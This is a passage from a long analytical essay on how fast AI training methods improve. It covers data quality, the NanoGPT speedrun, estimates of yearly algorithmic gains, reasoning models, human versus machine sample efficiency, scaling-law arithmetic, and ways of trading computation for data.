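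Improving the data is also different from building a learner that needs less of it. EfficientZero learned more than MuZero from the same two hours of play. A model trained on filtered text may learn no more from any given page, because the improvement comes from people removing the pages it learned little from. The 12.0-fold saving is also in computation, and if a developer divides computation evenly between parameters and tokens, it amounts to only about a 3.5-fold saving in tokens. That counts only the tokens left after filtering, not the text people collected and discarded.

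Synthetic data raises a similar problem. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the training computation, but someone first had to train BERT on the full amount of data.

Progress in data fits Christiano's description much better than the Transformer does. Millidge notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell training data, each take in around $1 billion a year, mostly from large laboratories. Laboratories pay experts to write questions and worked answers for one skill after another. This work is expensive and fairly gradual, and a rival with enough money can do the same.

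### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 on eight GPUs as fast as possible. It has a public record of every improvement. METR, a group that measures the abilities of AI systems, analysed the contest's history in April 2026. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup that averages less than 5% per record.

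METR sorted the records by how deep the idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas together gave a speedup of about 21x, which leaves only about 1.5x for deep ideas and breakthroughs. Many of the shallow and moderate ideas were as simple as switching to a newer software library, and one such switch gave a 30% speedup by itself. METR also sorted the records by origin. Techniques that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries gave 6.7x, techniques they adapted gave 3.0x, and ideas that originated in the contest gave 1.6x.

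The contest could hardly have produced anything but small gains, so this result gives little support to the view that progress consists of them. The model stays small, so an idea that helps only in large runs won't set a record. The category of imported ideas also hides where progress came from, since an idea that a contestant copies in an afternoon may have been a large win for its inventors.

The contest also started from a program that lacked many techniques the field already knew. A 31-fold gain in 22 months is about 6.5x a year. METR cites two analyses that compare the latest records with the original GPT-2 of 2019, and both find that compute efficiency rose only about 1.6x to 1.7x a year. Most of the contest's early gains came from catching up with known techniques, as with the retuning of Rainbow on Atari.

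At least one idea from the contest proved useful elsewhere. The third record introduced Muon, a new rule for adjusting a network's parameters, which the developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted. METR warns that the contest's history contains only the ideas that worked. Nobody knows how many failed attempts each success took, so we can't tell from this history how hard it is to find another improvement like Muon.

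### How much software improves in a year

A tenfold gain is remarkable only if the usual yearly gain is much smaller, and estimates of the usual gain range from 1.3x to 60x.

| Source | Gain per year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | about 60x | The least training computation any model has needed to reach a given level of ability |
| Ho, for Epoch AI | 10x (2x to 50x) | All improvements to training, including data and later training stages |
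| Dario Amodei | about 4x | Better algorithms and more efficient use of hardware |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.23x | Known improvements over the LSTM, 2012 to 2023 |
| The 2019–2025 recipe and data experiment | 1.57x | Public recipes and data together, in small runs |
| Byrnes | about 1.3x | Core learning algorithms since 2018, apart from the Transformer |

The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It measures how quickly developers can cheaply match an ability that someone else has already reached. They can copy published methods, train on a stronger model's output and choose data to suit known tests, so the figure is weak evidence of how fast the frontier moves.

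Ho thinks the evidence for his estimate of 10x a year is poor. The estimates he collected run from 1.1x to 300x a year. Several of them, including his own earlier work, assume that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. Correcting for this could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower. He also points out that 10x a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, although their designs don't look that different. He thinks better data and scale-dependent improvements explain much of the gain, but he isn't sure they are enough to account for a gain that large.

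Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that every leading company regularly finds new compute multipliers. Most are around 1.2x, some are around 2x, and occasionally one is around 10x. At his rate of 4x a year, a tenfold multiplier equals 1.7 years of progress, or about 13 multipliers of 1.2x. If a company found one tenfold multiplier every three years, that idea alone would account for more than half of its progress on a logarithmic scale.

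Amodei described tenfold gains in the most crowded part of the field, where Christiano expected smaller ones, and this supports Yudkowsky on an important point. But Amodei did not name the ideas behind those gains, so outsiders can't check whether each gain came from one idea or several, or how soon rivals had the same ideas.

Steven Byrnes doubts Amodei's total. A gain of 4x a year over seven years would be about 16,000x, and Byrnes thinks Amodei must believe in at least 3,000x. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes estimates a tenfold gain, also leaving out the Chinchilla correction. His estimate combines 2–3x for mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5x for five smaller changes together, and perhaps 2x for ideas that Gundlach and colleagues left out.

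He suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity. It then buys more chips, and the share falls to 40% because connecting them all is difficult. If its engineers bring the share back to 60%, the company might record a 1.5x gain from better software, although it has only recovered the share it had before.

Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a program that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after $73 of training. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train, roughly 600 times as much. He guesses that cheaper hardware contributed 6x, better learning algorithms 5x, engineering 2.5x and better data 8x. Excluding hardware, these gains multiply to 100x in seven years, or 1.9x a year. That rate is well below Amodei's figure, but GPT-2 is small by today's standards, and a comparison at that size leaves out improvements that help only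 larger models.

The estimates measure different things, so they may never agree on one number. One of Gundlach's co-authors commented under Millidge's post that many specific innovations have led to many specific new abilities, which are hard to measure in the same units.

### Did reasoning training bend the trend?

Reasoning training is the best recent candidate for a large win. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning, largely on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in maths and programming. The models learn to write long chains of steps before they answer.

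In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain from reasoning training. They fitted a curve relating the test scores of OpenAI's models to the computation used in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. They used it to estimate how much pretraining computation the non-reasoning model GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the full version of o1-preview. On a test of graduate-level science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much. Across several maths and science tests and two families of models, their central estimate was around 10x, within a range of 1x to 100x. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the original computation.

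The gain in Anthropic's models just about counts as a large win, but roughly half of it came from longer reasoning during each answer, which users pay for every time. Ho and Berg found no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks they checked.

Epoch AI also publishes an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. On this index, the best ordinary models improved by about 6 points a year, and the best reasoning models have improved by 14. On the day o1-preview came out, the trend line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for ordinary ones. By AI Impacts' method, this jump equals only about nine months of progress at the old pace.

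The change of pace has mattered far more. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Extending the earlier trend would have put that score in late 2029. AI Impacts found the same pattern in older technologies, where sharp changes of pace usually came with a jump.

The acceleration is clearest in maths and programming. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares how well eight kinds of curve predicted later results on four measures of ability. On three of the measures, separate lines for ordinary and reasoning models predicted best, with the reasoning line rising two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data can't rule out a gradual speed-up. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It uses unusual machine-learning tasks that allow five attempts and no outside tools,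 and developers have not focused their training on such conditions.

The timing raises doubt about whether reasoning training caused the speed-up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, puts the change in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* makes the same objection using a different measure, the length of tasks models can complete. On that measure, the faster trend began in about February or March 2024 and included several models without reasoning training.

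The early date is weaker evidence than it seems, at least for Epoch AI's index. The 2025 analysis used two lines that had to meet when the trend changed. If a trend jumps and also becomes steeper, the new line crosses the old one before the jump. With a 4.7-point jump and the two slopes above, the lines cross in early February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. A method that doesn't allow jumps would therefore put the change too early even if reasoning training caused all of it. It is harder to explain why ordinary models are also on the faster trend. Better data or other uses of reinforcement learning may have contributed.

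The index shows no slowdown so far, although forecasters had reason to expect one. The line for reasoning models, fitted to releases up to June 2026, predicted a score of 165.8 for mid-September, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166. In 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* calculated that if developers kept increasing the computation for reasoning training tenfold every few months, reasoning training would reach the limits of their total computation within about a year. Growth in that computation would then slow to around 4x a year, and progress might slow too.

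### Large wins and short leads

Reasoning training brought roughly a tenfold gain on important tests, and within months the trend that forecasters had been extending was no longer a good guide. This counts against the expectation that a field as crowded as AI was by 2024 would produce only small gains. Yudkowsky can fairly cite it as a case where large wins remained after many years of money and talent.

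Reasoning models did not give OpenAI a long lead. DeepSeek released its own, R1, in January 2025, just over four months after o1-preview, the first reasoning model. Epoch AI gives R1 139.7 points on the index, compared with 135.8 for o1-preview. OpenAI's full o1 was still three points ahead of R1, or less than three months of progress at the new pace.

The source of the advance also fits Christiano's view. One of the best-funded laboratories found it while working on a commercially important problem, and competitors quickly invested in the same thing. Christiano had expected wins after the Transformer to be smaller, and 10x is much smaller than the gain of hundreds of times that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the Transformer at large scale. But the two numbers are hard to compare, because one is based on loss and the other on scores from a few tests.

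For a government that wants warning of powerful AI, Christiano's claim is reassuring about the risk of a small group pulling far ahead in secret, since several companies had reasoning models within months. It is much less reassuring about when powerful AI will arrive, because the whole field sped up together.

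## Whether human learning proves that large gains are still to be had

The history of AI training contains only the gains that researchers have already found, so many people who expect more large wins point to the human brain, a learner that nobody has managed to copy.

1. People learn many skills from far less data than AI systems need.
2. This is because of how the brain learns, and not because people have extra data or a head start that the comparison leaves out.
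3. A computer could learn in whatever way the brain does.
4. So a far more sample-efficient learning method is possible.

The dispute is mostly about step 2. Because the gap is so wide, a large win here means a data multiplier of at least 100, which is also Core Automation's target.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, made the case that large gains remain in *The data black hole at the center of AI* in June 2026. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood, while developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. That is 50,000 times as much language as the person gets if the model trains on 10 trillion tokens, and a million times as much if it trains on 200 trillion.

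Patel's other examples involve physical skills. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel thinks Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience. A person can also learn within hours to operate a robot arm by remote control, but millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough to train a program to do complex, open-ended work. The hardware can't be the main obstacle if the robot works well with a person at the controls.

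The ratio of a self-driving system's time on the road to a new driver's waking life depends on which company's miles one counts. A 16-year-old has been awake for roughly 93,000 hours. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software, which at 30 miles an hour would take about 3,600 times as long. Waymo's cars have driven themselves about 200 million miles, which would take only about 70 times as long at the same speed, though Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

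Patel also compares people and models that have already had a general education. AI laboratories pay hundreds of experts to write examples and grading rules for each new skill, while a programmer doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. A model may also make thousands of attempts at a practice problem that a student tries once or twice. A head start can't easily explain these differences, because the model has already trained on trillions of tokens.

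### What people know before they start

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people's earlier knowledge helps them with a new game. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a monster, fetches a key and opens a door. They didn't tell players the goal. They then redrew the game to hide different visual cues, keeping the layout and reward the same, and made another version that changed how the ladders worked instead. They recruited 120 new players for each version.

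| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space looks solid, and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
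| Plain blocks replace the objects, among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden together | 20 | 40 |

In the last version, players wandered almost at random. Many gave up before finishing, so the average of 20 minutes probably understates the difficulty.

The game was too hard for the reinforcement learning programs of the time, so Dubey and colleagues tested one on a smaller game. People finished that game in about 3,000 actions, or 6,500 after the team changed its textures. The program took about 4 million actions either way. Hiding what the objects were didn't slow it down, since it had no knowledge of them to begin with. It needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its network's design relies on similar things looking alike.

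Hiding the familiar cues made people about 11 times slower in the large game. In the small game, the program needed about 1,300 times as many actions as people did. If hiding the cues slowed people by the same factor there, the program would still need more than 100 times as many actions. This estimate is rough, because the games differ and because players still knew a lot even with every visual cue hidden, including that things fall downward, that the left arrow moves a character left and that games have goals.

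Atari scores fit this explanation. EfficientZero V2 starts with no prior knowledge and beats the human score in 15 of the 26 games of Atari 100k after the same two hours of play. Such a program can already learn a fast game of reactions from as little play as a person needs. The games in which people still beat every program in its developers' comparison, such as Private Eye and Ms. Pac-Man, mostly require planned exploration, where a person's expectations help a lot.

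Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, 30 players saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal, and ended the game by going straight to her. A program that moved at random found hidden rewards along the way and collected almost four times as much reward as the players did. People learn quickly in part because their expectations usually suit the world they live in. Some of the human advantage may therefore come from good starting assumptions, which a program would have to acquire, rather than from a better way of learning.

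### How much data a child receives

Words are only a small part of what reaches a child's brain. The AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated in 2024 that a child's optic nerves carry about 1.15 quadrillion bytes in the first four years of life, 57 times as much data as a text collection of 10 trillion tokens. He assumed two million nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second for 16,000 waking hours.

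A 2026 essay on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, argues that most of the gap between people and machines disappears in a fair comparison. It lowers LeCun's estimate because measurements on guinea-pig retinas suggest about 10 bits a second per fibre instead of 80, and because the two eyes see nearly the same scene. Text collections have also grown, to as much as 40 trillion tokens. With these changes, a 12-year-old's eyes have delivered about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, which is still 15 times the roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits in the text, at four bits per token.

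Patel, by contrast, estimates that everything a person senses by adulthood amounts to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, far less than a frontier model's training text. At four bits per token, the essay's figure for sight alone equals 600 trillion tokens, thousands of times Patel's estimate. The two figures probably differ mainly because they include different amounts of the raw signal. Most of what the eye sends in one second repeats the second before, and nobody knows how much of the rest helps a child to learn.

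Patel and Steven Byrnes both reply that people can do without most of this data. Byrnes thinks over 99% of it is visual, yet people born blind, and even people who are both deaf and blind, are about as capable as anyone else except where the missing sense directly matters. Patel says deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words.

This is good evidence that people don't owe their intelligence to the volume of what they see, but it doesn't re-establish the million-fold gap. If 1% of a child's sensory data came from senses other than sight, a blind 12-year-old would still have received about a seventh as many raw bits as the text collection contains. Children also choose much of their data. One commenter on the essay noted that people can look for information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes, whereas a model in pretraining learns from whatever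 text its developers collected.

### What evolution could have passed on

Some people regard billions of years of evolution as the human equivalent of pretraining. Patel answers that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but it has about 3 billion base pairs at two bits each, so it holds only about 0.75 gigabytes. A model with 5 trillion parameters takes up 5,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter.

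Humans therefore can't inherit anything like a full set of trained parameters. They could inherit a good design, including the rule for changing connections, the rough wiring, and drives such as hunger and curiosity. Patel thinks evolution probably produced such a design, and that the equivalent of parameter training still happens within each lifetime.

The small genome partly supports the argument from existence, because it means the recipe for a very efficient learner is short. But a short recipe can be extremely hard to find, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce this one. The LessWrong essay suggests that developers could rediscover simple drives like curiosity fairly easily, but might need a lot of computation to reproduce the more specialized ones.

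### Children and language models given similar words

Giving a child and a model similar input avoids some of these problems. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, used parents' reports on 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. He modelled the odds that a child says a given word as a power of the child's age, t:

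$$\text{odds} \propto t^{\kappa}$$

If every hour of hearing language counted equally, κ would be 1, and doubling a child's age would double the odds. Frank found values between 10.6 and 13.3, so doubling a child's age multiplies the odds at least 1,500-fold. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after hearing it a few times at the zoo.

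He then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. The models' κ stayed close to 1. Each time the data grew by a given factor, the remaining error fell by about the same share, as the usual scaling formula predicts, whereas the children learned more and more from the same amount of speech.

This is some of the best evidence for step 2, because extra words can't explain the difference. It doesn't rule out the other explanations, since the models read transcripts and never saw a book or an ibex. Young children also have maturing brains and get better at pronouncing words they may already have understood. But Frank also thinks that children learn how to learn, for example by using the words they know to work out the meaning of a new one. Programs might acquire that ability through a different kind of training, without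 copying the brain.

Visual input can help a learner get more from a small amount of data. An earlier neural network learned to match words with the things they refer to from 61 hours of recordings of what one child saw and heard. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025) reports similar results with recordings from several children and with several network designs. These networks learned only to match words with things, which is much less than learning to talk.

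The content of the speech matters too. *Baby Scale* (2026), which trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard, concludes that researchers should consider the make-up of the input as well as its quantity. Methods can also be improved somewhat, even with text alone. Entrants in the BabyLM Challenge compete to train good language models on roughly as many words as a child hears, which *Once Upon a Time* (2025) puts at 100 million to a billion by age 13. That paper reports that the most promising improvements came from changes to the network's design and to what it is trained to predict.

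### Would a larger model close the gap?

Larger models need less data, and the brain is very large. Patel compares its 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, with about 5 trillion parameters in a frontier model. If a synapse is equivalent to about one parameter, people might learn from less data simply because their network is 20 times as big.

One way to test this is with the loss formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted. Its second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and its third is the loss added by training on only D tokens.

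Start with a compute-optimal model, one whose split between parameters and tokens gives the lowest loss for its training budget. Computation is proportional to N times D, so a developer with a fixed budget who adds 1% more parameters must use about 1% fewer tokens. The extra parameters shrink the second term by about α%, and the missing tokens raise the third by about β%. At the best split, the two changes cancel out:

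$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The second term is therefore β/α times the third. With unlimited parameters, the second term falls to zero, and the third can grow to equal the old sum of the two without changing the loss. If D′ is the number of tokens the unlimited model needs, then

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\beta}} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

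With the constants from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, even an infinitely large model would need more than a tenth of the data that a compute-optimal model needs to reach the same loss, a reduction by a factor of 8.5.

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original training runs from the colours of the points in a published graph and refitted the formula. They found that the original fit implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas their own fit gives about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended and used. The original team confirmed that its fitting software had stopped too early.

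| Fit | α | β | Data saving with 20 times the parameters | Data saving with unlimited parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 4.5x | 8.5x |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 4.1x | 7.1x |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, with five outlying runs included | 0.345 | 0.452 | 3.9x | 6.4x |

The correction hardly changes the conclusion, because a model the size of the brain would reduce the data needed by a factor of about four, and Patel is trying to explain a gap of at least a factor of 50,000.

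The limit applies only to models that start from the best split between parameters and data. By the same formula, unlimited parameters would cut the data needed to match Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 by a factor of about 80 to 170, depending on the constants. Part of the gap between people and small models therefore comes from the size developers chose. The size explanation still fails for Patel's frontier model, because 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens come to 20 tokens per parameter, which is already close to the best split.

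Unlimited parameters are also far outside the range of the fit. The five outlying runs had the fewest tokens per parameter, and some had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar training budgets. Besiroglu and colleagues don't know why. If large models with little data really do that badly, the saving would be even smaller. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the original advice on how to split a training budget, but that advice is for models trained on a normal amount of data.

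More importantly, the formula describes Transformers that learn to predict text, and another kind of learner would have its own constants. A method with a data multiplier of 1,000 would have a B about 12.5 times smaller if β stayed at 0.3658, and the fit doesn't rule that out. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve altogether. That seems right, but either better starting knowledge or a better learning method could put them there.

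### Byrnes and the claim that the gap dissolves

The LessWrong essay attributes the gap in sample efficiency between people and models to several causes combined. People start with years of experience and with evolved drives. The brain is bigger than current models, and it probably plans and practises inside a learned model of the world, as EfficientZero does and language models mostly don't. Developers have also had little reason to use text sparingly while it was plentiful. In the author's view, familiar methods can close most of the gap, though many of them would use more computation.

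The essay attributes self-driving cars' need for so much data mainly to the small size of their networks. Tesla's current car computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each, and the brain has over 4,000 times as many synapses. The loss formula implies that such a small network needs much more data, and that beyond some point no amount of data will make up for its size.

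A result from September 2026 supports the essay's claim that a well-trained network can learn new things quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, scored by how many actions a player needs compared with first-time human players. When the test came out in March, every frontier model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra had used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

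Astra's scores weaken Patel's point about learners that already have a general education, at least for small games. Astra scored 62.7% when it could keep only its notes, and 99.9% when it could also keep its earlier reasoning. The score counts moves but not the reasoning between them, so it measures sample efficiency, not computation. Astra also keeps what it learns in its notes and working memory, while a person who learns to drive still knows how years later.

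Byrnes, whom the essay criticizes, replied in the comments. He agreed that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with all of Waymo's data. He proposed a fairer test, in which a general learning algorithm would spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then get 30 hours in a car. He said that no known algorithm would then drive like a person. If one could, he argued, somebody would already have used it, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla are doing.

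His test gives the person and the machine similar experience, so it avoids most objections to Patel's ratios, but nobody has run it. The essay's author gave a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2, with about two years of varied driving and a few ordinary improvements, could learn to drive as well as a person. The enlarged model would need over 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's car computer, which might explain why no company has tried. The author also agreed that some algorithmic ideas are still missing.

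Byrnes argues much as Christiano does here, inferring from the lack of a product that the method doesn't exist. Byrnes rejects that inference when others apply it to undiscovered paradigms, but his two positions are compatible, because companies can try a known algorithm much more easily than they can discover an unknown one.

He also thinks practice inside a learned model is a poor explanation of human sample efficiency. EfficientZero can work through any number of imagined moves between two real ones, but a person replaying yesterday's events is mostly not paying attention to anything new, so the imagined practice replaces fresh data.

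Byrnes grants that it is coherent to think of the brain as an enormous language model, but he doesn't believe it, because brains keep learning and their circuits look nothing like the layers of a Transformer. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he estimates that the brain holds at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse. If that is right, counting every synapse as a parameter greatly overstates the brain's size, and size explains even less of the gap.

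The essay makes a good case that Patel's ratios exaggerate the difference between the brain and current learning methods. Its claim that nothing major is missing is less convincing. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to the difference, and the author's remedies include world models and continual learning, which nobody has made work at the scale of language models. Byrnes would call the missing part a new paradigm, while the author expects developers to assemble it from pieces they already have.

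### Possible, near and sudden

Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees with Byrnes that current algorithms lack something fundamental. Bouchard concludes that AGI is not close, because nobody knows how to supply what is missing, whereas Byrnes concludes that much better algorithms remain to be found. Byrnes guesses that a single gaming GPU could run human-level AGI and even train it from scratch. The essay's author thinks the training would take at least 1,000 times as much computation as the best consumer GPU can provide.

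The essay at first called Byrnes's and Bouchard's conclusions nearly opposite. Byrnes objected that they sounded compatible to him, and logically they are, since an invention can be far off and still need little hardware when it arrives. The author then reworded the sentence to say that the two disagree about risk and timelines. Since both accept the gap, that disagreement must come from their other beliefs, such as how hard the missing idea is to find.

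In the search model used for crowded fields, human learning is evidence that there is a win to find, but it doesn't establish the chance that a team finds it in a year, which could be 1% or 0.01%. People watched birds fly for thousands of years before anyone built a working aeroplane. One commenter on the essay thought that superintelligence might not be close at all, because no existing prototype could get there with more scale alone, but that someone could invent such a prototype at any time. Developers could then scale it up within a year, as they did with reasoning training in 2025.

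We also can't tell from the size of the gap how many steps it will take to close. Suppose the brain's advantage in sample efficiency is 1,000-fold. If one idea accounts for all of it, finding that idea would close the gap at once. If six independent causes each contribute a factor of about 3.2, different teams could find them years apart, and each discovery would look about as big as EfficientZero.

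Byrnes expects something closer to the single idea. His essay on sudden takeoff, *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), describes the old scenario in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computation. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have happened many years earlier. His counterexamples include a new shape of baseball bat that caught on in 2025. The bat shows that people can overlook a simple idea for decades, but bat design never attracted nearly as much effort as AI now does.

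A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* expects more warning, because programs for chess and Go took many years to pass through the range of human ability. The commenter also thinks developers would probably combine an early brain-like system with imitation of people, as they do with language models, to get useful results sooner. That would give other laboratories time to join in.

If the new system learned words the way Frank's children do, early tests could be badly misleading. With a κ of 11, a word that the system had an even chance of knowing at the end of training would have had only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being known at the halfway point. A laboratory that tested the system only once, early on, would probably abandon it, though plotting the results of repeated tests could show how steeply it was improving.

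## Gains in data efficiency that are paid for with computing power

Most known ways to make a neural network learn from less data work by computing more on each example. A data multiplier is therefore not a compute multiplier, though people often treat the two as the same. *Algorithmic Advancement in Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Alkire and Ahmadi, 2025), a survey for the research organisation RAND, for example, counts as data efficiency both algorithms that need less computation than the Transformer and algorithms that learn more from each training step.

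Suppose a new method needs k times less data than the old one but spends m times as much computation on each example. Then

$$\frac{\text{new training cost}}{\text{old training cost}} = \frac{m}{k} \qquad\qquad \text{compute multiplier} = \frac{k}{m}$$

The cost falls when m is smaller than k. Lee and colleagues (2026) trained language models on about 160 million tokens of artificial patterns before any text, and reported that the models then learned 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. At the low end of that range, a run that used to need 9 billion tokens of text needs 6.4 billion. The artificial tokens add only 2.5% to the computation per token of text, so m is 1.025, k is 1.4, and the cost falls to 73% of what it was. (Later experiments cast doubt on the gain itself.)

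A method that needs k times less data but m times more computation per token uses more computing power overall when m is larger than k. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes eight models of 1.8 billion parameters that each read the same 100 million tokens 32 times. Together they match a standard model trained on about a billion tokens, so k is about 10. But each token went through a network 256 times. If the standard model is the same size and reads its text once, m is 256, and training the eight models takes about 26 times as much computing power.

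### What a repeated token is worth

The simplest way to replace data with computation is to train on the same text several times. Each full pass is called an epoch. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models to measure how much the extra passes help. They trained one model with 8.7 billion parameters on the same 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an equally large model trained once on 178 billion unique tokens.

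They fitted a formula to the results. If U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass, the run is worth this many fresh tokens:

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

The constant R* is about 15. Early repeats are worth almost as much as new text, but no amount of repetition makes the run worth more than about 16 times the original text. The formula also gives how much extra computation can replace a given amount of new data.

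| Passes over the text | Worth in fresh text | Training computation, compared with using fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7x | 1.1x |
| 16 | 10.5x | 1.5x |
| 64 | 15.8x | 4.1x |

By this measure, training on the same text four times is nearly as good as training once on four times as much new text. The last row is too optimistic for ordinary training, because the formula leaves out overfitting, in which a network memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. Some of the models Muennighoff and colleagues trained for 44 passes began getting worse partway through.

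The four-epoch rule may not hold for large models either. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) tested models of 14 million to 600 million parameters and found that R* shrinks as the model grows and as it gets more text per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, the paper's formula gives an R* of about 14 for a model with 30 million parameters and 4 for one with 600 million. Extended to 70 billion parameters, it gives 0.6, so unlimited rereading would be worth less than one more corpus of the same size.

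That extrapolation is to a model more than a hundred times larger than any they trained, and it may be too pessimistic. For the 8.7-billion-parameter model above, their formula predicts that four passes would leave the loss about 2% higher than fresh text would, but the measured gap was 0.5%. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different text and model designs, but this is the only large run here to check the formula against.

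### Regularisation and ensembles

Regularisation is any change to training that discourages memorising. The usual kind, weight decay, shrinks every parameter slightly toward zero at each training step. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested how much regularisation can improve models trained on a fixed 200 million tokens with unlimited computing power. With ordinary settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. With weight decay up to about 30 times the usual strength, performance kept improving as models grew, and the largest model reached a data multiplier of 2.09 over the best ordinary recipe.

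Weight decay itself takes almost no computing power. It helps here by making very large models and many passes over the text useful, and both of those require a lot of computing power. A model with 1.4 billion parameters is 140 times as large as is usually recommended for so little text.

Kim and colleagues then trained an ensemble, which is a group of models that start from different random values and have their predictions averaged. Each model learns somewhat different patterns, so their errors partly cancel. Five models with 1.4 billion parameters reached a data multiplier of 3.75. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size. By the team's rule for setting up ensembles, the five models together made about 80 passes over the text.

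An ensemble also takes more computing power to use, since every member has to process every token. Distillation reduces this by training one model on text that the ensemble generates, mixed with the original text. When Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models into a single model of that size, it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. But distillation adds to the computing power needed for training.

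Their largest data multiplier, 17.5, comes from a test on mathematical text, and it may have needed no extra computation. They took a model already trained on general text and trained it further on 4 billion tokens of maths. An ensemble of four such models averaged 40.4% on three maths tests, against 39.2% for a single model trained on 73 billion tokens. If each of the four models made up to four passes over the 4 billion tokens, the ensemble would have processed at most 64 billion tokens in total, and so taken less computation to train than the single model.

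But the single model was a weak baseline, because it kept the settings from an earlier paper. Updating the model after smaller batches of text raised its score on the same 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, which closed 45% of the gap to the 73-billion-token result. The 73-billion-token run didn't get the same improvement, so part of the 17.5 figure comes from better tuning.

### The NanoGPT Slowrun

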